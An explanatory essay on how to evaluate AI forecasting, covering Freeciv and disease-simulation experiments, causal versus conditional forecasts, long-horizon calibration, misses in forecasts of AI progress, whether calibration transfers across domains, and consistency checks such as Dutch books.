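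The institute has since turned to Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can reload a saved game and play it forward many times. It has published two papers about this. The first, by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, came out in June and describes the method. The main experiment is in a November paper with the same short title, by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*:

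1. Five computer-controlled civilizations played each of eight games up to turn 60.
2. The researchers continued each game 1,000 times, up to turn 210. If a civilization lost its capital in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability was 30%.
3. Each of 24 models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen.
4. For conditional questions, the models then learned one fact about the later game and forecast again. The right answer was the event's frequency among the continuations in which that fact was true.

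When a fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. The average squared distance from the true probability was 0.119. A forecast that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games had a smaller average, 0.064, and no model beat it.

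The models also scored worse than the simple forecast on ordinary Freeciv questions (0.141 versus 0.074), and the gap was slightly larger than on the conditional questions, so these results don't show that conditional questions are a special weakness. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the results may understate what the models can do.

### Causal questions

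A correct conditional forecast can still give the wrong answer about cause and effect. Alexander's example is that voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the bad economy might then continue. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the election, and the winner has no effect on it:

| Economy before the election | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a recession afterwards |
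|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 40% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% |

The chance of a recession is 30% if the Democrats win and 17.5% if they lose. Both figures are correct, but the difference between them has nothing to do with the Democrats' policies.

The remedy is to compare cases with the same economic conditions. The chance of a recession is 40% in a weak economy and 10% in a strong one, whoever wins, so the result has no effect. Alexander suggests that an AI forecaster could do this for many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

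The method fails if an important variable is missing. It can also fail if the list includes something the election changes, such as the next year's tax rates, because holding that fixed hides part of the effect. The arithmetic is easier than choosing the variables. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models tables of counts, and their causal answers nearly always agreed with this kind of adjustment, but people asking real questions don't supply such tables.

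Researchers can test causal forecasts directly in simulations by changing one thing in a saved game and playing on. In June, Lee and colleagues did this by switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, though they describe these trials as demonstrations.

The November study used a disease simulator instead of Freeciv. Models read a report on an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This was easy to do, since it is well known that vaccines reduce infections. When forecasting infections without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a forecast from the textbook equations for epidemics, although the outbreak report contained everything needed to calculate that forecast.

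### Long horizons

Forecasts become less accurate further ahead. In the June study, the average error on numerical questions was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. A model can stay calibrated if it also becomes less certain, but the November study found that models' uncertainty didn't grow enough, or that their forecast ranges were in the wrong place. Lee and colleagues asked models for a value that the outcome had a 75% chance of staying at or below. Outcomes should exceed this value at most 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead they exceeded it 55.8% of the time. The researchers found the same failure in forecasts of historical US measles data.

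Raising long-range forecasts wouldn't fix this. An analysis of treasuries in the earlier Freeciv data found the opposite error. At the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below a value that only 10% should have fallen below. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), also on Freeciv, points out that models can do well by extending real trends but fail when they are too confident that the trends will hold.

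A short record can even favor the worse forecaster. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better Brier score than one who correctly says 2%. There is an 82% chance that none happens in ten years, so most ten-year records would give the worse forecaster the better score.

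For real long-range questions, we can often only compare forecasters with each other. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement makes a careless mistake less likely. But all three may share the same evidence and the same tendency to expect little change, so they could easily be wrong together.

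### AI progress

Good general forecasting records did not carry over to forecasts of AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical events, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

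| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
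| AI solves an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed an outcome in between. When the speed-up continued, those forecasts were all too low for the same reason, as in a contest where a hundred questions depend on one election. The company leaders' success may also be partly due to being optimistic during a period of fast progress. According to Alexander, some experts don't think AI is a special problem for forecasters. Forecasters also got some things right, including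 that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

We can't correct for this by raising every forecast about AI, because a model can greatly overestimate its own chances on particular problems, as ChatGPT did in the conjecture study.

Skill at forecasting AI doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay that correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and AI agents. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, but its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo thinks the two kinds of forecast need different methods, because extending a trend line works well for computing power but badly for political change.

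### Questions with no agreed answer

A calibration record is least informative about moral and philosophical questions. If a model is 80% confident that farming octopuses is wrong, nobody can check later whether it is right. A researcher could grade it against the opinion of philosophers in 2050, but that would test how well it forecasts philosophers' opinions, and the philosophers could all be wrong.

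Many practical questions involve both facts and values. Whether to ban a pesticide depends partly on how the ban would affect harvests and bees, which a model can forecast and researchers can later measure, at least roughly. It also depends on how much lost income for farmers is worth accepting to protect the bees. A good forecasting record is useful for the first question, but it gives no reason to trust the model's view on that trade-off. If the model gives only one figure, such as a 75% chance that the ban is a good idea, nobody can tell how much of it comes from the forecast and how much from the value judgment.

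Strategic questions pose a further problem because people see only the result of the option they chose. If a company enters a market and loses money, it might have lost even more by staying out. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, also argues that a forecast is often valuable because experts and decision makers have to think the problem through together. They lose that benefit if they just ask a model for a number.

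### Is calibration a general skill?

There is a reasonable case that good calibration in one subject carries over to others, because much of it consists of noticing how strong the evidence is and how shaky one's own reasoning is, which matters in every subject. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) provides some of the best evidence. It describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 forecasting questions, with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. The model's calibration also improved on SimpleQA's factual questions and on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, none of which involve forecasting. But an overconfident model can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence on every question, without getting better at telling which answers to doubt.

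Other training methods have also carried over to new questions. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a confidence estimator on trivia questions, and it worked almost as well on other sets of factual questions. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on trivia and graduate-level science questions outside its training data, though clear errors remained. *CHAIN* (2026), a forecasting method, had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, both on four familiar datasets and on four new ones. It could have ranked first on the new datasets even if its own error grew there, as long as the other methods' errors grew too.

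The models' rankings also carry over. Lee and colleagues found that scores on their simulations had a rank correlation of 0.90 with scores in Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with scores on Prophet Arena. Much of this agreement probably reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to do better at everything. After the researchers adjusted for that, the correlations were still positive but no longer clearly different from zero. Rankings are also weak evidence of calibration, because every model could be overconfident without changing the order.

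The opposing case is that forecasters have to earn calibration in each domain. A feeling of being 90% sure might be right 90% of the time in one subject and 60% in another, and only graded answers can reveal the difference. Several results support this:

- **Different platforms.** *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tried standard methods for correcting a model's stated probabilities on 3,208 Kalshi questions from outside the original dataset. They made the ECE worse, though both sets consisted of forecasting questions. A new method held up.
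- **Different subjects.** In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), two training methods gave equally low calibration errors on computer code. When the researchers moved the trained models between code and math, one method kept its advantage and the other fell behind.
- **One direction only.** *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, improved confidence estimates on medical cases. Training on medical cases did not help with HotpotQA.
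- **Different tasks.** The model that Kadavath and colleagues trained to assess itself on trivia did much worse on story completion.

Calibration seems to carry over best between sets of short questions that need similar reasoning, and how far it carries over depends on the training method. Measuring this requires questions with known answers, so these experiments can't show how well calibration carries over to moral questions and provide little evidence about forecasts for 2045. A model's ranking of its own answers may be more dependable than its percentages, as it was for ChatGPT's conjectures.

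### Checks that need no answer

Even if nobody knows the answer, we can check whether a model's probabilities fit together. In the election example, the Democrats have a 60% chance of winning. The overall chance of a recession must therefore be

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 25%

If a model gives these conditional forecasts but puts the overall chance of a recession at 35%, at least one of its figures is wrong. Figures that pass this check can still be wrong, because a model that doubles every recession figure, to 60%, 35% and 50%, is just as consistent.

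Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by how much money someone could make from it. They asked 15 models about the next day's share prices, one question per session. In one case, the model gave a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations and a 38.33% chance of one between 0 and 1. It then gave 81.67% to the whole range from −1 to 1, though the two parts add up to 78.33%. If a winning bet pays $1, someone who buys both narrow bets for 78.33 cents and sells the wide one for 81.67 cents keeps 3.34 cents whatever the share price does. Such a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book.

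The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But consistency depended heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make inconsistency about ten times as large. Andrews and Sarkar also stress that a forecaster can be perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

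Memory can distort consistency tests too. A model that remembers every outcome can answer 0% or 100% each time, and its answers will be perfectly consistent with one another. Consistency on past events may therefore be weak evidence of how consistent the model's forecasts of future events are.

A model's inconsistency can also help identify which of its answers to doubt. Potash asked models for a probability directly and then, in separate sessions, for the numbers needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average. Within every model, larger differences tended to go with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). But even when the two probabilities nearly matched, the direct answers were off by the equivalent of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

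Another check is to reword the question. Potash worded some questions in three ways, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistency mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. More of Gemini's stayed the same across wordings, so averaging would help less. A model that answers 95% to every question would pass a rewording check perfectly.

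The remaining option is to test the model on related questions that will resolve. Suppose a model gives a 7% chance that the number of colds will halve by 2040, which it gets by multiplying three estimates: a 40% chance that a treatment passes its final trials, a 70% chance that regulators then approve it, and a 25% chance that enough people use it. Researchers can ask the same model about hundreds of other drug trials that end within a year. If only 15% of those it rates at 40% succeed, the first estimate is probably too optimistic, and replacing 40% with 15% lowers the final figure from 7% to about 2.6%. Forecasts of trial results don't test the last estimate. The closest evidence for that would be forecasts of how many people take up other new treatments and vaccines.
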